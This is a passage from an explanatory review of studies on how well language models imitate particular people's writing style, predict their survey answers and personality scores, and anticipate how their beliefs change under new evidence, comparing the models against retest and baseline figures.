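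More recent models have had similar trouble when guided by prompts alone. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six models available in January 2026 on 100 Amazon reviewers, chosen for their consistent styles. They measured stylistic distance with a neural network trained to recognise authors. Two reviews by the same person were on average 0.20 apart, and two by different people 0.37. An imitation counted as successful if it was less than about 0.26 from the reviewer's own text.

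Most of the models struggled to meet this standard, and most produced imitations closer to their own typical style than to the reviewers'. Gemini 3 Pro appeared to do best, but it reused whole sentences and phrases from the sample far more than human reviewers repeat themselves. Such copying can inflate any similarity score unless researchers check for it. Chakrabarty and colleagues checked and found that their fine-tuned models had not reproduced passages from the authors' books.

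### Asking people who know the original

A reader who knows an author may notice things that software misses when it compares texts. For an early experiment reported in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, a 2020 model, on the works of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model. Participants who differed in how much they knew about Dennett saw all five answers to a question and tried to pick out his.

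The 25 experts on Dennett picked out his answers from the model's 51% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The researchers had expected them to score 80%. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs scored 48%, and 98 people with no special background scored near chance. On two of the questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own.

An expert who made that mistake had found the machine's answer more typical of Dennett than the one Dennett wrote, but Dennett might still have disagreed with it. The researchers warned that the model could copy his style without reliably giving his views. A test of his opinions would have to compare the claims in the answers, or ask Dennett which answers he accepted.

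The *Individual Turing Test*, which used ten years of one volunteer's private messages, did something similar with a private person. Guo and colleagues sampled 60 prompts, half everyday chat and half questions about opinions and preferences. For each prompt, judges ranked the volunteer's real reply and five simulated replies by how likely each was to come from the volunteer. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years. Five were strangers who had only a short profile of the volunteer's work, education and demographics.

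The friends put the real reply first more often than any simulated one. The strangers preferred replies from a model with a memory system but no fine-tuning, ranking them significantly above the real ones. The strangers had only a profile to go on, so they could judge little more than whether a reply suited someone of that education and occupation. A model that imitates a role type can therefore outrank the real replies of an unusual volunteer.

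Fine-tuning helped the simulations most in everyday chat, where short, informal replies mattered, while retrieval and memory helped more with opinions and preferences. Combining fine-tuning with either retrieval or memory worked best overall. Friends ranked retrieval with fine-tuning above retrieval alone in 69% of comparisons, and above fine-tuning alone in 61%.

Style and opinions need separate checks, as one example shows. When asked about favourite films and shows, the fine-tuned model named mysteries and science fiction. The model with retrieval named action and fantasy, especially *The Lord of the Rings*, and the combined version named science fiction such as *Interstellar*. A specific title makes a reply sound well informed, but the three replies suggest different tastes, and the paper doesn't give the volunteer's own answer to compare them with.

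As Guo and colleagues added older messages, the simulated replies shared more wording with the real ones, until the record reached about eight years. After that the overlap levelled off and then fell slightly, perhaps because the oldest messages reflected how the volunteer used to talk. All of these results come from one volunteer and one model with seven billion weights, so a stronger model might fool the friends too.

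Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, tested imitation in live conversation. In their *Personal Imitation Game*, a judge chats with two participants at once and has ten minutes to decide which one is a particular person the judge knows. The other is an impersonator, either a human friend or an AI system. The three discuss an imaginary problem, such as how to get a baby elephant down from the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules forbid personal questions like "What did I give you for your birthday?". In this study, the AI system imitated one of the researchers using ten years of that person's messages.

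Twenty of the researcher's friends and colleagues acted as judges and correctly picked the researcher over the AI in 13 of 20 rounds. In another ten rounds, the AI competed against friends pretending to be the researcher, and the judges chose the AI in seven. Neither result differs significantly from chance. The judges' true success rate in the first test could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%, so the study doesn't show that people who know someone can no longer tell that person from an AI. The judges also weren't allowed to ask personal questions, which would have been the easiest way to expose an impostor. The comparison with human impersonators is still useful because it gives a realistic idea of how well anyone can imitate someone in a short chat.

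### Whether an AI twin judges people as its owner would

An AI twin that sounds like a particular person could still rate the people it talks to differently than that person would. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, tested this using recordings of video calls between strangers, who afterwards rated how much they had liked each other from 1 to 7. The researchers made twins of 710 of these people, who formed 355 pairs that had met. Each twin was a model with 27 billion weights and a prompt containing the person's age, sex, education, Big Five scores and three excerpts from their other calls. The paired twins had simulated first conversations, and then the model, prompted as each person, rated the other.

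The average of the two simulated ratings correlated at 0.28 with how much the two real people liked each other on average. This was close to the 0.32 the same model reached by reading the real conversation. A statistical model using the pair's questionnaires reached 0.24, and adding the ratings they gave to and received from other partners raised the correlation to 0.33.

The researchers used swap controls to test what the ratings depended on. The correlation disappeared when they substituted a simulated conversation between two other people's twins, but most of it remained when they kept the original conversation and gave the model someone else's personal description for the rating step. The ratings therefore depended mainly on how the conversation went, and much less on whose judgment the model was supposed to reproduce.

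The researchers also tried to make the twins sound more like their owners. They trained an adapter on the participants' speech and, for each person, calculated a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. The combination did not improve predictions in the planned test, and in a later exploratory round it lowered the correlation by 0.18. Twins with the adapter repeated whole sentences in about 70% of conversations, compared with 6% for ordinary twins, and the steering vectors predicted their owners' speech no better than using no vector. The test shows that two common methods failed, but it leaves open whether a twin that really sounded like its owner would predict better.

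To study individual judgment more directly, Ye and colleagues also had the twins rate partners after reading transcripts of the real calls. When two people had liked each other to different degrees, the twins identified which one liked the other more only 53–54% of the time, which is not reliably better than guessing. Their ratings still reflected something about the individual, since they followed the owner's ratings slightly more closely than the partner's. The twins also gave much lower ratings than people did, averaging 4.3 to 4.5 compared with 6.0.

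Telling the twins their owners' average rating of other partners raised the twins' own average rating to 5.7. But the twins seem to have relied on this number instead of weighing it against the conversation. Giving them another person's average lowered the correlation between their ratings and their owners' from 0.28 to almost zero. A simple formula that combined the owner's past ratings with the rating the twin gave before being told about them did at least as well as telling the twin.

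In the most promising method, a separate statistical model predicted the owner's ratings. After each call, the twin answered seven questions, such as whether it felt liked and would want to talk again. The statistical model learned from other people's calls how to combine these answers with the owner's questionnaire and past ratings. Adding the twin's answers raised the correlation with the owner's ratings from 0.20 to 0.26, a gain that narrowly missed statistical significance. The answers did not help identify which of two people liked the other more, and accuracy was about 61% with or without them. The model had only one to three past ratings from each person, enough to suggest how generous someone is but probably not which people they tend to like.

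## Predicting a person's opinions and traits

Opinions are easier to test than style, because researchers can ask a person and a simulation the same question and compare the answers. Two large American studies did this with more than a thousand people each, and their results seem to conflict. In one, simulations given a person's interview and survey answers came within seven percentage points of the person's own consistency. In the other, simulations given more than 500 answers per person were no more accurate than those given 14 demographic facts. Studies of European survey panels from 2026 help explain the difference.

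### Interviews with a thousand Americans

Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 adults in the summer of 2024, then gave them the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire on subjects such as work, religion, race relations and government spending. The participants also filled in a Big Five questionnaire, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

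In the latest version of the study, from November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 answered as each participant, using five kinds of input that ranged from demographic facts to the interview and survey answers together. When the input included survey answers, the researchers removed the ones the model was to predict.

The table shows how often each method gave exactly the participant's answer to 150 questions from the General Social Survey. The last column shows what share of the gap in accuracy between the most common answer and the retest each method closed.

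| Method | Exact matches | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0% |
| Participant's own paragraph | 59.7% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| Smaller model, fine-tuned, with interview and survey answers | 75.2% | 79% |
| Participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

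The best prompted simulation has a normalised accuracy of 72.8/79.5, or 92%, but always giving the most common answer achieves 59.3/79.5, or 75%. The 67% in the last column is a fairer measure. It is still a strong result, since the Twin-2K-500 twins scored below a similar baseline in Ahn and colleagues' analysis.

The widely quoted figure of 85% comes from the 2024 version of the study, which used interviews and an older model, GPT-4o. The November 2026 version leaves out 27 questions that nearly duplicated interview questions. In that version, interview-based simulations using GPT-4o reached 83% of participants' own consistency on the retest, and those using Claude Opus 5.5 reached 88%.

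The participants' own paragraphs were almost useless. The researchers had asked people to describe themselves as they might to a stranger, and a typical example mentions family, sport, travel and restaurants. Such a paragraph may give a vivid impression of someone without revealing what they think about gun permits or how much they trust banks.

The fine-tuned model, Qwen3.5-27B, was trained on other participants' data and their answers to the same questions. Without this training, it scored 69.0% with the same inputs. With the training but given only demographic facts, it scored 62.2%, so the method needed both the training and the personal data. Decision trees, an ordinary statistical method, reached 72.6% using demographics and survey answers, about as good as the best prompted simulation. But like the fine-tuned model, the trees had to learn from other people's answers to each target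 question. The main reason to use a prompted model is that it can answer questions nobody has been asked before.

For the Big Five, the average errors are more informative than the correlations. The correlations look even better here, at 0.73 with demographics and 0.86 with the interview and survey answers, compared with 0.95 for the retest. But they are calculated within each person, so they can be high even if a simulation captures only the tendency of most people to rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic. With demographics alone, the average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as for predicting the average for everyone. The interview and survey answers together reduced it to 0.47, about half of the way to the retest error of 0.30.

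### What the interview supplies

To find out where the interview's advantage came from, Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 search 200 participants' transcripts for the answer to each of the 150 questions. The transcript stated the answer in 10.5% of cases. In another 31%, a reader could infer it with reasonable confidence.

Some of the inferences are nearly certain. A participant who has been on disability benefits for 17 years probably has no supervisor at work, and one who says "I usually vote in every election" probably voted in 2016. Others are much less certain. The model inferred one participant's view of the death penalty from their statement that they were very liberal in almost all situations. That inference relies on what liberals usually think, so it would fail for a liberal who supports executions.

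The transcripts stated or implied the answers to about 70% of questions about facts, behaviour and self-description, but only about 25% of those about political, social and moral attitudes. Survey answers predicted attitudes better, while interviews were better for background, work, religion and well-being. This probably explains why the two inputs did equally well overall, and why using both worked better than using either alone.

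The same pattern appears in the personality results. The interviewer asked about stress, depression and hard times, and the transcripts contained explicit or implied answers to 84% of the neuroticism items but only 29% of the openness items. The error on neuroticism fell from 0.76 with demographics to 0.62 with the interview, while the error on openness fell from 0.58 to 0.51.

The interview simulations scored about five points higher than the demographic ones even on questions whose answers the transcript neither stated nor clearly implied. They may have combined many weak clues. This is hard to confirm because the same model made the predictions and classified what each transcript implied, and it may have used hints that it did not classify as clear enough.

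The participants' exact wording mattered little for accuracy. When the researchers replaced each interview transcript with a bullet-point summary, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%, so the summaries kept about 92% of the interview's advantage over demographics. Fine-tuning on a person's messages makes a simulation sound more like them, but knowing what they said is mostly enough to predict their survey answers.

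The model was still 67.1% accurate with a random 80% of the transcript removed, keeping about three quarters of the advantage. Park and colleagues conclude that a much shorter interview might be enough. That seems plausible, but a random fifth of a two-hour conversation still touches on health, money, politics and religion, so a 24-minute interview about someone's childhood might not work nearly as well.

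### Nineteen new studies

The other large study used the Twin-2K-500 data. Each participant spent about two and a half hours in total answering questions over four rounds. The questions covered 14 demographic facts, 19 personality tests, cognitive ability, economic preferences, classic experiments on biases, and willingness to pay for products. The first evaluation of twins built from these answers did not compare them with twins built only from demographics, and it relied on well-known experiments whose results might have been in the model's training data.

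For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Tianyi Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies in spring 2025, and 1,784 took part in at least one. Researchers with different specialities designed the studies, which covered subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy, luxury goods, hidden fees and the sharing of false news. GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions as each participant, usually with all of that person's earlier answers in the prompt. The table shows averages over the 164 outcomes the researchers had registered in advance.

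| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here measures how close the answers were, not how often they matched exactly. The full record improved accuracy by only 0.014 over no personal data, and the difference from demographics was not statistically significant. The correlation rose, so the twins captured some of the differences between people, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variance in people's answers.

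The correlations varied a lot between questions. They tended to be higher for questions about personality, cognitive skills and interactions with technology. They were lower for politics and for questions where one answer was more socially acceptable, perhaps because a model trained to be a polite assistant tends to choose that answer.

Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, several Gemini models including Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on Twin-2K-500. The ordinary GPT-4.1 with its randomness set to zero did best overall, raising the correlation to 0.232. A summary about a tenth as long as the full record worked nearly as well.

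### Weak individuation and stereotyping

Peng and colleagues tested whether the twins' answers were closer to the real person's or to more generic ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed from the person's by 0.252 on average. They differed by only 0.175 from the answers the model gave without personal data, which the researchers took as a sign of weak individuation, and by 0.132 from the answers of twins built from demographics alone, which they took as a sign of stereotyping. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

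A good predictor could also fail these tests. In the invented poll about pharmacists, the best prediction from one of Dr Matos's columns was 0.9 points from the average for doctors with her profile and 2.1 points from her own answer. It would therefore count as a stereotype under the stereotyping test, even though it made the best possible use of the column. The distances measured for the twins confirm that the full record changed their answers only slightly, but they don't show whether GPT-4.1 failed to use useful information or the record contained little of it.

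Park and colleagues replied by running similar tests on 200 of their own participants. As Peng and colleagues would have predicted, simulations built from demographics agreed with a generic simulation (one given no information about the person) on 75% of questions and with the real person on only 61%. Simulations given the interview and survey answers agreed more often with the person (73%) than with the generic simulation (64%). Participants agreed with their own earlier answers 80% of the time.

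Passing this kind of test is strong evidence that the simulations used individual information, because even a good predictor can fail it. The simulations may still lean towards generic answers. Many people do give the generic answer, so some agreement with it is correct. The 64% agreement would be too high only if the participants agreed with the generic simulation less often than that.

The evidence that the simulations do more than stereotype is less decisive. Simulations built from participants' own paragraphs matched a demographic simulation more often than they matched the person, by 15.6 percentage points. Simulations given the interview and survey answers matched the person more often, but only by 3.6 points.

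The simulations also made conservatives too consistently conservative and liberals too consistently liberal. Among the real participants, the average correlation between an attitude and political ideology (ignoring its sign) was 0.26. It was 0.57 in the demographic simulations and 0.38 in the better ones, which used the interview and survey answers. A simulation of someone with an unusual mixture of views is therefore likely to lose some of that mixture.

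### Whose opinions the models get wrong

Accuracy also differs between groups, which Peng and colleagues call representation bias. Their twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. One possible cause is that the training text contains more writing by educated people. Moderates may be easier to predict simply because a cautious guess near the middle of a scale is never far from their position but can be far from an extreme one.

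Richer data reduced several of these gaps in Park and colleagues' study. The difference in accuracy between the political groups the model predicted best and worst was 7.9 percentage points with demographics alone, and 5.2 points with the interview and survey answers. The participants' own consistency also differed by 5.2 points between groups, so much of the remaining gap may reflect how stable people's answers are. The gap by education fell from 6.9 to 2.7 points. But the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points, and interviews alone increased the gap by race from 1.8 to 3.6.

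Twins can also be systematically biased. Compared with the people they represented, Peng and colleagues' twins were more inclined to think that people are fair and trustworthy, more willing to pay taxes for healthcare and more favourable to regulating hidden fees. They also had fewer objections to hiring algorithms and targeted advertising, and they gave lower creativity scores to ideas labelled as human. A company that used such twins to predict whether customers would accept an AI product would probably get an overly optimistic answer.

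Park and colleagues found almost no liberal or conservative bias in their simulations' answers to 92 questions related to ideology. The simulations based on demographics were 0.03 standard deviations too liberal, and those based on the richest data were 0.01 too conservative. This is compatible with the finding of a bias in favour of technology, because such a bias need not show up on a scale from liberal to conservative, and the General Social Survey asks little about algorithms.

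### Why the two studies differ

Part of the disagreement comes from **how accuracy is measured**. A near miss gets no credit if only exact matches count, but it scores high if closeness counts, so scoring closeness makes weak predictions look better and leaves less room for improvement. In the Big Five results, for example, the interview and survey answers closed half of the gap to the retest, but accuracy rises only from 0.84 to 0.88 when calculated as Peng and colleagues did.

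That gain is still far larger than the 0.002 by which the full record beat demographics in the 19 studies. The correlations also differ greatly. For General Social Survey questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.64 between the simulations and the participants. Their method estimates the correlation between the opinions assumed to underlie the answer categories, which usually gives a higher figure than an ordinary correlation, but it is unlikely to raise 0.20 to 0.64.

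The **choice of model** mattered less than the personal data. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 raised the accuracy of simulations based on interviews and surveys from 68.3% to 72.8%, and of those based on demographics from 56.2% to 60.4%. With either model, using interviews and surveys instead of demographics added about 12 percentage points. The better model seems to have improved predictions for everyone without getting much more out of each person's record.

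Results from Germany support the same conclusion. Kinzinger and Hartmann used three open models small enough to run on a single graphics processor, yet they reached correlations across people of up to 0.59, three times the average in the 19 studies. Their twins represented 500 members of a household panel. The prompt contained up to 728 survey answers plus demographic facts, and the models predicted answers to 183 other questions. With one of the models, Qwen 3, accuracy rose from about 0.65 without personal data to 0.71 with demographics and 0.76 with all the data. The total gain was 10.8 points, compared with 1.4 points in the 19 studies.

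In Park and colleagues' own comparison, survey answers did as well as interviews, so the interviews don't explain why their results differ from those for the Twin-2K-500 twins. The number of survey answers doesn't explain the difference either, because the twins had more of them than Park's participants gave.

The form of the input can affect accuracy, though. When Kinzinger and Hartmann gave models a written summary of each person's survey answers, two of the three models were six or seven points less accurate than with the original questions and answers. One participant had chosen the lowest of six ratings for whether she reacts with annoyance when others take attention away from her. In the summary, this became a statement that she doesn't, which doesn't distinguish her from someone who chose the second-lowest rating. Summarising an interview lowers accuracy less, perhaps because spoken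 answers are less precise to begin with.

The best explanation is how **close the questions are to the data**. Peng and colleagues had already objected that nobody outside the 2024 interview study could tell how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. The screening for duplicates answers part of this objection. Including the 27 duplicates would have raised the interview simulations' accuracy from 69.4% to 72.4%, so overlap of that kind explains only a small part of their success. Outsiders still can't check the transcripts, which the researchers keep private because the life stories could identify people. After collecting the data, three of the study's authors founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations.

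A person's answer to a closely related question can help a model predict their opinion, even if the two questions aren't duplicates. When the survey-based simulations had to predict whether someone thinks sex before marriage is wrong, the prompt could include that person's view of sex between teenagers, which is an excellent clue. By contrast, the participants in the 19 studies faced new scenarios about subjects such as hidden fees and hiring software, and their personality scores and economic preferences may have had little to do with these scenarios.

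Peng and colleagues have direct evidence that their data had limited predictive value. They trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, on the full records of up to 650 participants and their answers to the question being predicted, yet its average correlation stayed below 0.29. A larger sample or a better method might find more, but the result suggests that the twins' poor results were due at least as much to the data as to the language model. The twins' correlation matched that of XGBoost trained on about 180 people, which is respectable for a system that had seen nobody's answers to the question. Their accuracy matched that of XGBoost trained on only about 75 people.

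The German results fit this explanation. Kinzinger and Hartmann removed near-duplicates and then randomly divided the remaining questions between the prompt and the test, so a test question about housing would usually have had several other housing questions in the prompt. Most of the test questions were about housing, work, income, family, migration and other life circumstances, and only about 4% were about attitudes, values and personality. Answers to such factual questions are closely related, since someone who rents a flat, for example, is unlikely to report mortgage payments. A correlation of 0.59 on this set of questions doesn't mean that the twins could predict opinions equally well.

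A Dutch study, *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), used data from a panel that has surveyed the same people for years. In one of its two tasks, models received a person's answers to one-off surveys from before 2023 and had to predict their 2023 answers to the panel's regular questionnaires on health, personality, politics and other subjects. This task was harder because the two sets of surveys often covered different subjects and the answers could be years apart.

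Like Park and colleagues, they counted exact matches. GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers with no personal data, 50.7% with background facts, and 53.1% when it also had a summary of the person's earlier answers and the most relevant of those answers. The best result from any model was 53.6%. Personal answers added only two or three points to background facts, compared with 12 in the American interview study, although both studies used the same measure and recent models. Some of the difference may be because the Dutch simulations received a summary and a selection of answers rather than the whole record. Without a retest, it is also impossible to say how much better the simulations could have done.

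Jia and colleagues emphasise a different cause, the variety of people's answers. The simulations did best on questions with few options where most people agree, and worst on people who gave rare answers. Variety makes any question harder to predict, but it can't fully explain why personal data helped so little. In Germany, personal data helped most on the questions that a model without it usually got wrong. It raised accuracy by 8.6 points on the hardest third of questions and by only 2.2 points on the easiest third.

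The Dutch study also tested whether people who gave similar answers had similar simulations. The researchers grouped the real respondents by how similar their answers were, then did the same with the simulated ones. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance, most simulations scored close to 0 and the best scored 0.13. A simulation can evidently match half of a person's answers and still group that person with the wrong people.

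Simulations based on one survey may also be able to predict answers to another survey on a related subject. Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, simulated people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain, using either seven demographic facts or about 175 survey answers on health, work, money and family. They tested attitudes that affect saving for retirement, such as willingness to take financial risks. The demographic simulations clustered around the average, while the survey-based ones varied more, as real people do.

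Garzón and colleagues also built simulations of Americans from General Social Survey data and gave them questions from an earlier study of retirement saving. That study found that people saved more if they thought about the future, tolerated risk and knew about retirement planning, and that the effect of each factor depended on the others. Both kinds of simulation reproduced the separate effects, but only the survey-based ones reproduced any of the combined effects, and they got the size or direction of some wrong. This is encouraging evidence that personal data can be useful beyond the original questionnaire. But the earlier study had surveyed different people, so the researchers could check only the overall pattern, not any individual's answers.

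Park and colleagues' study contains a better test of whether closeness between the data and the questions matters, because the same simulations also played the economic games. The interviews almost never gave a basis for predicting what a person would do in the games, and the richer data did not improve the predictions. But the games also differ from opinion questions in that they involve choices with real money. A cleaner experiment would be to give the Twin-2K-500 participants the two-hour interview and then predict their answers in the 19 studies again. If the correlation stayed near 0.2, the distance between the data and the questions would be the likely cause, whereas a sharp rise would mean the interviews had supplied something that 500 survey answers had missed.

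## Predicting how a person changes their mind

Suppose Dr Matos and her neighbour Paulo both rate their support for street surveillance cameras at 4 out of 10. Dr Matos dislikes the idea of a company storing footage of her patients entering the clinic. Paulo doesn't mind being filmed but doubts that cameras prevent crime. Then the city announces that operators will delete all footage after two days. Dr Matos raises her rating to 7, and Paulo stays at 4. If the city had instead published figures showing that burglaries fell by a fifth on streets with cameras, Paulo would have raised his rating and Dr Matos might not have.

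A simulation that answers 4 for both of them has their opinions exactly right. To predict what they will think next, it also needs to know why they answered 4. Li and colleagues build this into the definition of a belief in their HugAgent benchmark:

belief = (stance, weights on reasons)

The stance is a rating from 1 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), and each weight, from 1 to 5, is how much a particular reason matters to the person. Dr Matos's belief might be a stance of 4 with weights of 5 for privacy and 2 for crime, while Paulo's is a stance of 4 with weights of 1 and 5. An update is the change in a belief under new evidence:

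new belief = U(old belief, evidence)

U stands for whatever the person does with the evidence. It could be Bayes' rule, but Li and colleagues treat that rule as an ideal to compare people with, not as a description of what they do.

### Interviews that map a person's reasons

HugAgent covers three American policy debates: universal healthcare, public surveillance cameras, and zoning rules that would allow taller apartment buildings. More than 120 people took part, and the researchers kept 54 after removing those who repeated themselves, persistently disputed the task, wrote too little or mentioned fewer than five distinct concepts. The remaining participants are probably more articulate than average, which may make them easier to predict.

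Participants filled in a questionnaire about their background, their stance on each policy and the weight they gave each reason. The questionnaire then described several hypothetical scenarios, and after each one participants rated their stance and the most relevant reasons again.

A chatbot also interviewed them and built a map of their reasons. Concepts that a participant kept mentioning, or mentioned with confidence, became points on the map. Once the map had three important concepts, the chatbot began asking how they were connected, for example whether privacy protection raised or lowered the participant's support for cameras, and how strongly. The answers became arrows from causes to effects. Li and colleagues describe this as thinking aloud, but explaining an opinion to a chatbot is closer to justifying it afterwards, and a justification is weaker evidence of how someone thinks.

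The benchmark has 356 items about current beliefs and 1,386 about updates. In one of the surveillance interviews, the participant said that safety was the priority and that people would oppose a system they couldn't trust. The belief item is whether this person thinks more accurate and reliable technology would have a positive or negative effect on support for cameras, and the correct answer is positive.

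In the update item, operators keep the footage for only two days and check it only after a problem. The model must predict the participant's new ratings, which were 8 for the stance, 4 for privacy, and 1 each for freedom and for the worry that the policy would become permanent. Predictions count as correct if they fall within two points on the ten-point stance scale or one point on the five-point scale for reasons, so any stance from 6 to 10 would pass. As in this example, most update items are about reasons rather than stances.

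### Current beliefs are easier than updates

The table shows the accuracy of some of the models when they had the participant's full context, meaning their background, interview and survey answers.

| | Current beliefs | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Participants themselves, two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0% | 68.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 67.6% |
| GPT-4o | 74.7% | 63.1% |
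| Qwen-max | 77.4% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.3% | 58.2% |
| Commonest answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| Random guessing | 51.9% | 43.1% |

Most models scored 75–78% on current beliefs and 58–69% on updates. Always giving the most common answer does well on updates, partly because the scoring counts near misses as correct. On a five-point scale, for example, always answering 3 is correct whenever the person answers 2, 3 or 4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closes 54% of the gap between this baseline and the retest score on current beliefs, and 38% on updates. Qwen-max closes 61% and 2%, so a model can be among the best at predicting what people believe but barely beat the baseline at predicting how they would change their minds.

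All the models were better at predicting the new stance than the new weights. GPT-4o, for instance, got 70% of the stances right but only 62% of the weights. The gap matters because the weights are what distinguish Dr Matos from Paulo.

Eighteen people repeated the study, and the researchers dropped five whose background answers no longer matched. Even with only 13 people left, the gap between the best model and people's own consistency on updates is too large to be due to who happened to take part. Allowing for chance differences between participants, the model might score as high as 73%, while people's consistency is unlikely to be below 81%. The two ranges overlap for current beliefs. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 may have narrowed both gaps.

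### Missing that a change occurred

To find out what goes wrong, Li and colleagues split the prediction of a change into two steps. Change detection is how often the model correctly predicts whether a person's rating changed. Direction is how often it correctly predicts a rise or a fall, counting only cases where both the person's rating and the predicted rating changed. In healthcare, GPT-4o scored 49% on detection and 89% on direction, while people scored 80% and 97% on the retest.

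The benchmark combines the two into a single score for directional accuracy:

directional accuracy = 0.3 × detection + 0.7 × direction

For GPT-4o in healthcare, this gives 0.3 × 49 + 0.7 × 89, or 77%, which looks respectable even though the model did no better than chance at telling whether anything had changed. Li and colleagues conclude that models tend to keep a person's old view when the person would have revised it, but that when they do predict a change, it is usually in the right direction.

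The high score for direction may require little knowledge of the individual. In one scenario, universal healthcare saves each household $3,000 a year. Almost anyone whose opinion changes after hearing this will become more favourable, so a model could get the direction right without reading any interviews. The models failed to predict who would change their mind, which depends more on the individual.

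The figures are also less precise than they look, because the reported percentages appear to come from only about 47 items in healthcare, 24 in surveillance and 21 in zoning. GPT-4o's score for direction in healthcare was identical in all five runs, and with so few items it probably means 8 correct out of 9, or 16 out of 18. Its detection scores were higher on the other two subjects than in healthcare, at 66% for surveillance and 61% for zoning. The detection score doesn't distinguish missed changes from false alarms, so it isn't enough to establish that models are biased toward predicting no change.

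### Whose interview, and on what subject

Li and colleagues used swap controls to find out what the models' predictions relied on. The table shows the results for GPT-4o and for Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller open model.

| Information about the person | GPT-4o, current beliefs | GPT-4o, updates | Qwen, updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own context, same subject | 74.7% | 63.1% | 59.0% |
| Own context, another subject | 58.6% | 44.6% | 33.1% |
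| Another person's context, same subject | 54.5% | 39.3% | 38.2% |
| Demographics only | 58.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |

When GPT-4o predicted a person's reaction to a change in camera policy, another person's views on cameras were no more useful than demographics alone, so the model evidently used what this particular person had said. The person's own views on healthcare were not much help either. Li and colleagues infer that models match a question to related statements on the same topic, without picking up a way of reasoning that the person applies across topics.

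The results also fit a simpler reading, that people's reasons differ between subjects. Dr Matos's concern for privacy explains her view of cameras but has little to do with the height of apartment buildings. The benchmark has no baseline from people who know the participants, or even from strangers who have read the same interviews. Li and colleagues decided against human raters because the ratings would measure an outsider's interpretation and not the person's own consistency. That is a good reason to use a retest as the upper benchmark, but a simulation is also an outsider's interpretation. If Dr Matos's friends also scored about 45% after reading her views on another subject, the drop would no longer look like a failure of the models.

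Another problem is that every control scored well below the 58.2% achieved by always choosing the most common answer, and some scored below random guessing. With little relevant information, the models evidently made systematic errors, perhaps because they overestimated the weight people give most reasons. Some of the 23 points that GPT-4o gained from a person's own context may therefore come from correcting these errors. The context included survey answers, so a model might also do fairly well by repeating the person's earlier ratings with small adjustments. Comparison with a baseline that repeated those ratings unchanged would show how well the models predict change, but the benchmark doesn't report one.

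The usefulness of an interview on another subject also seems to vary between people. The researchers looked at four participants more closely. When GPT-4o had an interview on another subject instead of the same subject, the share of updates it predicted correctly fell from 92% to 84% for one participant and from 64% to 29% for another.

### Why more of the interview barely helped

When Li and colleagues increased the context from five questions and answers to the full interview, accuracy on current beliefs rose by about five points, though that gain was uncertain. Accuracy on updates stayed within one point of where it started. Context length made no difference for 43% of the combinations of participant and subject.

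The likely explanation is that an update depends on a few facts. A broad interview helps with items about current beliefs because they cover many factors. But for predicting how Dr Matos will react to a two-day limit on footage, the most useful fact is that storage is what bothers her. Once she has said so, fifteen more answers about cameras add little to the prediction.

An experiment with 23 of the surveillance participants supports this. When the researchers kept the first seven answers and replaced the rest with questions and answers about the weather, accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly. When they removed the first seven and kept the rest, accuracy fell sharply. Participants had usually given their decisive reasons early.

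An interview about zoning that the researchers published in full shows how this happens. The participant objects to denser housing because of crime and says so in the first answer. The reply to the thirteenth question begins "That's what I've been talking about this entire conversation". The chatbot then asks fourteen more questions, including whether small changes in "Negative Effect" would matter. Someone with a single overriding concern is an extreme case, but the example suggests that the later questions may have been poor. If so, a better interviewer could make longer interviews more useful.

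Longer contexts can also do harm. They made one model more confident in its wrong predictions about healthcare and surveillance. Retrieving only the relevant exchanges avoids some of this harm. Given the five exchanges closest in meaning to the question, Qwen2.5-32B predicted updates with 59.2% accuracy, the same as with the whole interview. With five exchanges chosen by matching words, its accuracy was 51.9%.

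### Reactions to real arguments

In HugAgent, people imagine a new situation, and they may not know how they would react. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) measured actual reactions instead. In the study, 391 people in the United Kingdom rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed with statements about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs. They then read three Reddit comments on each topic, rated their agreement again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six models did the same task in the role of each participant, given the person's starting stance, familiarity with the topic, demographics and personality.

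The models' average errors ranged from 0.64 to 0.90 points. Their mistakes differed from those in HugAgent. Here, people usually kept their original stance, but the models predicted changes more often than they occurred and underestimated their size.

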